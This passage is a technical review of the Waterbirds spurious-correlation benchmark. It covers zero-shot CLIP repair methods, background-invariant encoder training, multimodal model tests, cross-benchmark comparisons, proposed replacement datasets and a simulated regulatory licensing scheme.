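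Prompts can list kinds of birds instead of using the two class names. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) averages the embeddings of many labels for each class and ignores the parts of the picture that best match a background label. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that changing the sentence around the class name made little difference to a version of their method, but more specific bird names consistently raised worst-group accuracy. Papers should therefore report the exact prompt with any zero-shot score.

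### Repairing the prompts and embeddings

The simplest fix is to name the background in the prompt. With four prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird with land background", the model can match a mallard in a forest without having to ignore the trees. But this can lower worst-group accuracy, which fell from 31.9% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14. PerceptionCLIP, a variant that first infers the background and then classifies the bird given that background, reached 54.1%.

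Another approach is to remove the background from the embedding. If b is a vector of length one that points in the "background" direction, the corrected embedding is

z′ = z − (z · b) b,

which has no component along b. The difficulty is finding b. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) compares several sources for it, with these worst-group accuracies:

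| Source of the background direction | CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text naming land or water | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| Text naming the scene, such as "bamboo forest" | 46.6% | 44.2% |
| A random Places photograph | 42.7% | 48.3% |
| A photograph of the same kind of background, land or water | 54.8% | 66.8% |
| A photograph of the same type of scene | 57.9% | 71.3% |

Photographs of a matching scene worked better than text, possibly because CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy separate regions, so a direction found in text doesn't quite fit the images. The method chooses the matching text or photograph by looking up each test picture's background in the dataset's metadata, which someone using CLIP on new pictures would not have.

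*Translation* shifts the embedding by a set amount instead of removing a component. The shifted embedding is z′ = z − c b, where the size of the shift, c, must be calibrated on training data. TIE does this using text descriptions of the backgrounds and the true background label of every test image. TIE\* infers the labels instead, which lowers worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 from 78.8% to 61.6%.

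Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call their own method density-aware translation (DAT), but it adjusts the similarity scores and leaves the embeddings where they are. Their argument is that cosine similarity ignores the shape of each group's cloud of embeddings. Two pictures can be equally similar to a description although one is typical of the group and the other lies far outside it. DAT corrects for this in four steps:

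1. Choose 56 reference pictures from each of the four groups in the training set.
2. For a test picture and a group, find the ten nearest reference pictures. Divide the test picture's distance to the tenth by the same distance for each of the ten neighbours, and average the ratios. The result, D, is close to 1 for a picture that fits the group and higher for one that does not.
3. Divide the picture's similarity to the group's description by D^λ, where λ is 10 for Waterbirds. (A tiny constant added to D prevents division by zero.)
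4. Average each class's two corrected scores with its similarity to the plain class description. Choose the class with the highest score, counting both the averages and the separate group scores.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list for the main repair methods. Orth-Cali removes background directions from the text embeddings. RoboShot uses a language model to identify features that might mislead, then removes the corresponding directions from the image embeddings.

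| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | 41.4% | 31.9% | 35.4% |
| Prompts naming backgrounds | 43.5% | 10.4% | 49.8% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.8% | 54.1% | 48.2% |
| Orth-Cali | 55.0% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| RoboShot | 54.4% | 45.2% | Unclear |
| TIE, true backgrounds | 71.4% | 78.8% | 53.0% |
| TIE\*, inferred backgrounds | 61.2% | 61.6% | 34.1% |
| DAT, true groups for the references | 75.1% | 83.3% | 75.1% |
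| DAT\*, inferred backgrounds | 64.0% | 79.8% | 63.7% |

(The missing RoboShot entry is printed as 69.6%, but the average and gap printed beside it imply 53.6%.)

DAT has the highest scores, but it uses the most information. Its 224 reference pictures have class and background labels and include all 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. Group subsampling trains on the same number of pictures, 56 from each group. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues still call DAT zero-shot because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

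With λ = 10, the reference pictures can also easily outweigh the text. If the similarities to two descriptions are 0.25 and 0.24, a difference of 0.4% in D cancels the gap. DAT may therefore work much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on a small balanced training set. Even DAT\* needs the class labels of its reference pictures.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports an average gain in worst-group accuracy of 32.3 points over plain CLIP, and a gain of 44.6 points with ViT-B/32. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes a way to find better prompts, includes a Waterbirds comparison using CLIP's ResNet-50. The worst-group accuracies are all between 41% and 49%, although the averages are between 87% and 93%.

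### Training an encoder to ignore backgrounds

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, from May 2026, changes the image encoder itself. It starts from the observation that the embedding of a composite picture is close to a sum:

embedding of the picture ≈ embedding of the bird + embedding of the background.

The researchers tested this on 300,000 composites of everyday objects and Places scenes. The cosine similarity between the two sides averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a network of the same type trained on ImageNet labels. The background therefore remains a strong and fairly separate part of the embedding.

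Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), uses this in two stages. It first pastes one bird onto many random backgrounds and averages the embeddings to get the bird's "anchor". The bird's part stays the same in the average, while the backgrounds average out to something nearly identical for every bird. BAP then trains the encoder so that new pictures of the bird, on any background, have embeddings close to the anchor. Afterwards the researchers freeze the encoder and fit an ordinary linear classifier to the Waterbirds training set.

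They compared BAP with a data-matched control. The control trained on the same composites for the same amount of computing time, but it learned to predict "waterbird" or "landbird" directly instead of matching anchors. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

| Encoder | CLIP, 95% link | CLIP, 100% link | SigLIP 2, 95% link | SigLIP 2, 100% link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
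| Data-matched control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

In the top row, fitting a classifier to data with a 100% link lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 51.3% zero-shot to 24.5%. With BAP, the strength of the link made almost no difference.

The control shows that anchors help but account for the smaller part of the improvement. With the 100% link, training on the composites with ordinary labels raised CLIP's score by 47 points, and switching to anchors added another 20.

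The composites also make the 100% result less surprising. BAP builds them from CUB birds and Places scenes, the sources of Waterbirds, and chooses the backgrounds at random. The encoder has therefore already trained on many images of waterbirds on land, much like a classifier trained with background swapping, even though the linear classifier never trains on one.

BAP requires a small number of birds already cut out of their images. With 50 birds, each placed on at least 16 backgrounds, accuracy was within 3 points of the result with about 5,000 birds. Using rough masks lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, while using simple boxes around the birds lowered it from 91.6% to 82.5%.

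The anchors matter most on real photographs. When the researchers replaced them with two random vectors, one per class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on a test of synthetic images but fell as low as 11.7% on real photographs. An encoder can evidently learn to ignore backgrounds in synthetic images while losing much of its other knowledge.

### Asking a multimodal language model

Multimodal language models take a picture and a question as input and answer in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested three open models on Waterbirds, although they doubted that it was a suitable test. They worried that a model might fail because the pictures look artificial, not because it relies on the background. They also pointed out that the dataset is designed to teach a classifier a misleading link between bird and background and then remove it, whereas these models never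 train on that link. They preferred real photographs for their main experiments.

Their prompt defined "waterbird" by listing the seabirds and waterfowl from the 2019 paper, then asked whether the picture contained one. The accuracies were:

| Model family | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
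| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

Worst-group accuracy alone would be misleading here, because the models differ in how readily they answer "yes". LLaVA rarely answers "yes", so it misses most waterbirds on land, while Llama often does and so misclassifies 61% of landbirds on water as waterbirds.

Compared with land, a water background raised the share of "yes" answers for landbirds by 32 points with Qwen, 22 with LLaVA and 32 with Llama. For waterbirds, the increases were 13, 46 and 14 points. The artificial look of the pictures can't easily explain these differences, since the birds are pasted in all four groups. Hosseini and colleagues also interpret the gaps as a sign that the models rely on backgrounds. Their doubts apply more to the absolute scores, which might be higher on real photographs.

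Roder and Schweighofer tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, in June 2026. They asked it whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species, told it to ignore the background, and requested a one-word answer. Worst-group accuracy was 70.6% and plain test accuracy was 86.5%. The worst-group accuracy was far better than that of their zero-shot CLIP, but slightly below the 74.9% of their ResNet-50 trained with ERM. They report that performance dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background.

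That result reflects both how well the model recognizes birds and how well it follows a warning. CLIP received no comparable warning. The prompt also didn't define a waterbird, so Qwen3-VL could be marked wrong for reasonably calling a kingfisher one. For both reasons, its score isn't directly comparable with those in *SpurLens*.

### Whether the dataset still separates strong models

The remaining differences between models adapted to Waterbirds are too small to be useful. With SigLIP 2's features, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports 93.2% for BAP, 92.2% for last-layer retraining on balanced groups and 91.3% for automatic feature reweighting. Each gap is about the size of the sampling error. The 100% variant still separates methods that need minority-group images from those that don't, but the best methods now exceed 90% on that variant too.

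Zero-shot scores vary much more, from 13% for LLaVA to 71% for Qwen3-VL among the multimodal language models. Waterbirds can therefore still distinguish these models, although some of the variation comes from the prompts.

Nobody seems to have published Waterbirds scores for the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still make these mistakes. Some of the dataset's labels are probably wrong, so a zero-shot worst-group score well above 93% would be suspicious and could mean that the model was trained on the dataset.

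*SPELUNKA* (2026), a tool for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models, uses Waterbirds as a check with a known answer. It picked out "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the test pictures without any bird or background labels. This is a fairly easy check, since every picture has one of these backgrounds.

### Whether the pictures were in the training data

Waterbirds' source photographs have been online for years, so training data collected from the web could include some of them. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) lists CUB among the datasets that may overlap with CLIP's training data. Because OpenAI has not released that data, outsiders can't check directly.

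Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched public pretraining collections for images from several well-known benchmarks. They found some overlap for every benchmark they examined, up to about 10% of the images. They did not examine CUB, but they cite an earlier study that found less than 1% of CUB and of Places in a large collection of Instagram pictures. That finding is weak evidence about newer models trained on other data.

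Searching for the finished Waterbirds composites would be harder than searching for the original photographs. Ramos and colleagues look for images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings. When they cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures, their looser threshold caught only 16% of the altered copies, and a new background could change the embedding even more. A search would therefore need to include the original CUB photographs, because a model could have seen the birds even if the search found none of the composites.

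Seeing a CUB photograph in pretraining would probably help a model recognize that bird, especially if the caption named the species. It would not teach the model the 95/5 link between bird type and background in Waterbirds, because the CUB photograph has its original background. Overlap between CUB and the pretraining data could therefore make zero-shot scores too high, but it is unlikely to explain the large gaps between backgrounds.

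## Whether a good Waterbirds score carries over to other datasets

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but in the first WILDS experiments it helped on only one of the ten datasets. Koh and colleagues compared it with ERM and two methods designed to make a network's features depend less on the domain. CORAL penalizes differences in feature means and covariances between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. The scores below use each dataset's official metric, and higher is better.

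| Dataset | Type of shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Domain generalization | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Domain generalization | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Domain generalization | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Domain generalization | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Domain generalization | 51.2 | Not run | Not run | 47.9 |
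| CivilComments | Subpopulation shift | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Hybrid | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Hybrid | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Hybrid | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Hybrid | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The exception is CivilComments, the only one of the ten datasets with a pure subpopulation shift like that of Waterbirds. Group DRO gained 14 points there, although its 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%. CORAL and IRM gained about 10 points, but the team attributes this to its implementation, which upsampled comments from the minority domain. Those gains are therefore evidence for upsampling rather than for features that don't depend on the domain.

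### Known groups and new domains

Group DRO trains a network to do well on any mixture of its training groups, which is enough for a subpopulation shift like the one in Waterbirds. Camelyon17 instead tests the network on a new hospital, which is not a mixture of the training hospitals. Group DRO gives the most weight to the training hospital with the highest loss, but the test hospital may not resemble it. That hospital might have the highest loss only because its slides are the hardest to classify.

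A method for new domains needs features that stay useful when the domain changes, and CORAL and IRM aim to learn such features. This is probably hard partly because domains also differ in ways that matter for the task. Wildlife cameras in different places photograph different animals, so forcing the features of their images to have the same distribution can remove information about the species. Koh and colleagues also point out that CORAL was originally designed for a different problem, in which unlabelled data from the test domain are available.

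These baselines are now out of date. By 2022 the best FMoW entry on the WILDS leaderboard had reached 47.6%, close to the 48.6% that a standard model scored in 2021 after training partly on images from the test years. Much of that progress may come from stronger pretrained networks, which leaderboard entries were allowed to use.

Progress is harder to see on CivilComments. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* lists 72.0% for group reweighting, 70.0% for Group DRO and 69.3% for JTT. On Waterbirds, the same table shows Group DRO ahead of reweighting, 91.4% to 87.6%. That order reverses on CivilComments, but the gap there is no larger than the variation between runs.

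Even for a subpopulation shift, a method needs the right groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets, including versions of CivilComments and CelebA, while varying the groups. In their chest X-ray dataset, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. A model that relied on pacemakers would have unequal accuracy for men and women on such data. Balancing the data by sex and diagnosis, the obvious response, changes nothing because each combination of the two already makes up a quarter of the training set. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis does break the misleading link between them.

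Across the four datasets, some groupings did much better than ERM and others did much worse. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its groups are already defined using the attribute that causes the failure. Someone applying Group DRO to new data would first have to find the corresponding attribute.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much broader comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 trained models. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the datasets were three collections of chest X-rays, a set of hospital notes and four other image datasets. One of those four, NICO++, shows 60 kinds of object, animal and plant in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. For each method and dataset, the team tried 16 random settings, chose the one that did best on validation data and repeated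 it with three seeds.

Their framework divides an input x into core features c, which determine the label *y*, and an attribute *a*, such as the background. By Bayes' rule,

P(*y* | x) = [P(c | *y*) / P(c)] × [P(*a* | *y*, c) / P(*a* | c)] × P(*y*).

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which should be the same in training and test. The second is the evidence from the background, and the third is how common the class is. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds are on land, compared with 74% of all birds. If we ignore c in the second factor, a forest background multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by 0.05/0.74, or about 0.07. In the test set, the corresponding factor is 1.

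Yang and colleagues derive four basic shifts from the last two factors. They then retrained either the features or the final classifier on balanced data and measured the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ERM:

| Shift | What happens in training | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes with the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
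| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Retraining the last layer therefore helps with the first and third shifts, but not with the other two. Waterbirds has the first three shifts, while NICO++ has the last three, and at least one of its combinations of object and context has no training images. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is good evidence that ERM's features are good enough to handle spurious correlations, but weak evidence that they are good enough for unfamiliar contexts.

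The next table gives worst-group accuracies in the hardest setting, with no attribute labels for training or validation, so Group DRO and DFR used the classes as groups. CRT trains a network normally, then refits its classifier on balanced classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert (X-rays) | NICO++ | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 59.9% |
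| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 74.7% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 13.7% | 28.8% | 52.9% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 74.6% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 38.0% | 66.2% |

Learning from Failure beat ERM by 6 points on Waterbirds but lost to it by 7 points on average across datasets. DFR beat CRT by almost 13 points on Waterbirds, but their averages are practically equal. Much of DFR's lead on Waterbirds probably comes from the balanced validation set, which few other datasets offer.

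The study's results on choosing models without group labels are more encouraging. On six datasets, not including Waterbirds, picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class* gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice. Picking by overall accuracy gave a gap of 15.0 points. Using worst-class accuracy also avoids a weakness of the class-difference rule, which can favour a classifier that is equally bad at both classes.

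Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Their models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so a chest X-ray model could detect more of the disease in its worst group while producing many more false positives.

### How far the benchmarks agree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used the published results of Yang's team to check whether different benchmarks favour the same methods. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated Pearson's correlation, r, between the methods' worst-group accuracies. The value of r is close to 1 if methods that do well on one benchmark do proportionately well on the other, close to 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if methods that do well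 on one tend to do badly on the other.

Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second-worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets. However, that analysis used the baseline table above, so each correlation is computed from at most four methods.

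They then propose three requirements for a benchmark that is supposed to compare methods for spurious correlations:

- *ERM failure.* Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power.* Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
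- *Convergent validity.* The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic called K, which compares an ERM model with one trained on reweighted groups:

K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM model)].

K is high if discouraging the model from using the spurious attribute makes it much better at predicting the worst group. K is near zero if the group is hard for some other reason. Unlike a count of how often the label and attribute occur together, K also reflects how easily the network can learn each.

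The researchers plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. A benchmark has convergent validity if agreement falls as the difference grows, and its validity score is the steepness of that fall. The researchers re-ran 22 methods with group labels available and added two datasets of their own. Citybirds replaces the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe in which the continent is too hard to recognize to be a useful clue.

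| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
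| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds meets all three requirements and ties for the highest convergent validity. ERM fails moderately on it. Its discriminative power is well below that of CelebA or CheXpert, which is consistent with the small gaps between published methods.

ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, fails all three. MultiNLI fails the third. This matters for Group DRO because most of its lead in the 2021 comparison by Idrissi's team came from MultiNLI. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for this purpose, which its makers never intended.

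The tie for first place is less impressive than it looks. Citybirds has the same birds and group sizes as Waterbirds, and the researchers made it with the same script. The two have equal values of K and should agree closely, which makes the measured fall steeper for both. A fairer test of Waterbirds would leave out Citybirds.

### Whether disagreement is a defect

By the study's own standard, benchmarks with different values of K should give different results. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but not of NICO++. The disagreement between them, the most striking in the paper, therefore counts in favour of Waterbirds. It is a problem only for someone who averages the two scores or expects either one to measure general robustness.

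The reversal is also fragile. In Yang and colleagues' table of results without attribute labels, DFR is the best method on both NICO++ and Waterbirds. Across the table's 17 methods, scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of about +0.4, which falls to about −0.1 without DFR. Bell and colleagues used a different set of results from the same study, presumably the one with attribute labels. If so, DFR had to balance 360 combinations of object and context, some with very few pictures, instead of 60 classes, which could easily have ruined its classifier.

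Sampling error is a further problem. The NICO++ test set has 17,483 pictures, or about 49 for each of the 360 combinations, so its smallest groups must be tiny. Bell and colleagues report NICO++ scores of 33.33% for Group DRO, 35.56% for group resampling and 37.78% for the best method. These match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, the total from three runs on a group of 15 pictures. If the worst group was that small, the best method beat Group DRO by only two answers in 45, and the standard error of a single run was about 12 points. Bell and colleagues argue that saturation can't explain the disagreement, because scores vary about as much between methods on NICO++ as on Waterbirds. But with groups this small, chance alone could produce much of that variation.

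A more useful test is to choose a method on one benchmark and apply it to another. Bell and colleagues did this by giving each dataset the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. LISA, which mixes pairs of training examples, was best on Waterbirds in their re-run. It scored 71.1% on coloured digits, the highest of any method, and 88.5% on Citybirds, 2 points below the best. Citybirds was a fair guide to CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with a similar K. Reweighting, the best method on Citybirds, scored 74.0% on CheXpert, where the best method reached 75.1%.

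The advantage over using Group DRO everywhere was small. On Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects from around the world, choosing by the closest benchmark scored 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for Group DRO. On MetaShift it did worse, scoring 72.3% compared with 75.9%. Calculating K also requires group labels, so someone who doesn't know which attribute is misleading can't use the procedure.

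### Proposed replacements

Spawrious changes both the pictures and the shift. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, then removed those whose automatic captions didn't mention a dog. The finished dataset has 152,064 pictures. The classes are equally large, so balancing them can't help. (The paper also argues that class balancing removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds, but in the experiments by Idrissi's team it raised worst-group accuracy by less than a point.)

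In the *one-to-one* version of Spawrious, each dog breed has its own usual background in training. Its easy setting has two training sets, with 97% of bulldogs in the desert in one and 87% in the other, and the rest on a beach. All the test bulldogs are on dirt, the usual background of labradors. In the *many-to-many* version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share another two, and the pairs of backgrounds swap at test time. The test combinations of breed and background never appear in training, so Spawrious combines a spurious correlation with domain generalization.

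The table gives average test accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50. All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds.

| Version | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 80.6% | 75.5% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
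| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 61.0% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Average | 70.2% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 77.5% |

On Spawrious, CORAL is 5 points ahead of Group DRO on average, although it generally failed on WILDS. One possible reason is that every training set in Spawrious has the same mix of breeds, so making the features match across sets, as CORAL does, doesn't erase real differences in the labels.

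The ranking on Spawrious also depends on the network. MMD-AAE, which uses an autoencoder to align features from different domains, had the highest average with ResNet-18 (71.9%). With ResNet-50 it scored 70.2%, level with ERM. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels according to how badly ERM did, without a theory behind them. In 2024 Mitchell and colleagues claimed the best results on Waterbirds and CelebA for their method of training two networks side by side, but only comparable results on Spawrious.

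SpuCo, a software package with its own datasets, uses real photographs. Its SpuCoAnimals dataset takes landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs from ImageNet and has eight groups. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports these scores:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.3% | 80.3% |
| Group DRO | 36.7% | 50.7% |
| Group balancing | 41.1% | 49.9% |

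Group balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 33 points but lowered average accuracy by 30. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's best result lowered adjusted average accuracy by only about 3.5 points, so the loss can be much larger than Waterbirds suggests. The current version of the SpuCo paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), adds a second dataset, SpuCoSun, and compares eight methods. It focuses on cases with more classes, more groups and spurious features that networks learn slowly. Slowly learned spurious features directly challenge methods like JTT, which assume that a network learns the misleading feature first.

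UrbanCars adds a second misleading clue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that reducing a network's reliance on one clue can increase its reliance on the other. Waterbirds can't reveal this failure because the background is the only clue deliberately linked to the label.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests vision-language models for spurious correlations in general settings rather than in a single task with known groups. The best model scored 37.9% in June 2025, a result that shouldn't be applied to models of late 2026.

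### The case for keeping Waterbirds

None of these datasets has replaced Waterbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, still uses it alongside CelebA, coloured digits and the WILDS version of CivilComments. Roder and Schweighofer used both Waterbirds and Spawrious, which is probably better than replacing one with the other.

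The best argument for Waterbirds is that researchers know what causes the failure and can change it. Bell and colleagues used this to check K. K rose, as it should, when they strengthened the link between bird and background. It also rose when they added noise to the birds, because the background became relatively more useful, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They could alter birds and backgrounds separately because CUB includes masks of the birds.

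Waterbirds also takes little compute to use because it has only 4,795 training pictures, compared with 162,770 in CelebA and 338,134 in the largest X-ray dataset in *Change is Hard*. A researcher can try dozens of settings and seeds, which matters because a careless search can move the ERM baseline by 20 points. Pretrained models have saturated Waterbirds, which makes it less useful for comparing methods but doesn't affect these uses.

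### A simulated licensing scheme

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses Waterbirds to test a regulation instead of a training method. In its hypothetical setup, a regulator wants to keep models that rely on spurious features off the market but can observe only the models' outputs. Because providers know more about their models than the regulator does, the regulation makes them bet on their own compliance.

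In the simulation, one provider has an ERM model and the other has a Group DRO model, both based on ResNet-50. The scheme works as follows:

1. The regulator defines a set of prohibited behaviours. Here it contains every mixture of an ERM model's results with those of a random guesser.
2. A provider pays an entry fee of 15 and declares how its model behaves, as a probability distribution Q over test results.
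3. The regulator uses 300 test results to find P\*, the prohibited distribution most similar to the provider's.
4. For further results z₁, z₂ and so on, the provider's licence allows it to earn

min[15 × Q(z₁)/P\*(z₁) × Q(z₂)/P\*(z₂) × …, 250].

If a model's behaviour is in the prohibited set, its licence can't be worth more than the fee on average, so a rational provider won't take part. A compliant model tends to produce results that are more likely under Q than under P\*, so the product grows. If it grew by 1% per picture, for example, it would rise from 15 to the cap of 250 in about 280 pictures.

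Averaged over 30 runs, the Group DRO provider's licence reached the cap, while the ERM provider never recovered its fee. Singh and colleagues also compared the two licences on 100 pictures and found that almost all of the difference came from minority pictures, such as waterbirds on land. Tracing the difference to these pictures requires a test set with known groups, which Waterbirds provides.

A rule such as "at least 75% accuracy in every group" would not fit the scheme. Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licences can admit every compliant provider and deter all others only if the prohibited set is closed and convex. Convex means that any mixture of prohibited behaviours is also prohibited. Suppose one model scores 95% on waterbirds on land and 60% on landbirds on water, and another has the reverse scores. Both fail the rule, but a provider that picks between them at random for each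 picture scores 77.5% on both groups and passes.

Singh and colleagues treat this as a way around the regulation, because neither model has improved. Whether it is evasion is debatable, since users of the combined service would get 77.5% accuracy in both groups. They suggest regulating a weighted average of the group accuracies instead. That satisfies the theorem, but it lets a provider offset a poor result in one group with a good result in another, which worst-group accuracy is meant to prevent.

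The simulation was also fairly easy for the regulator, because it built the prohibited set from an ERM model and then had to recognize an ERM provider. If a model relied on some other misleading feature, it could behave differently from everything in that set, and the regulator could license it.
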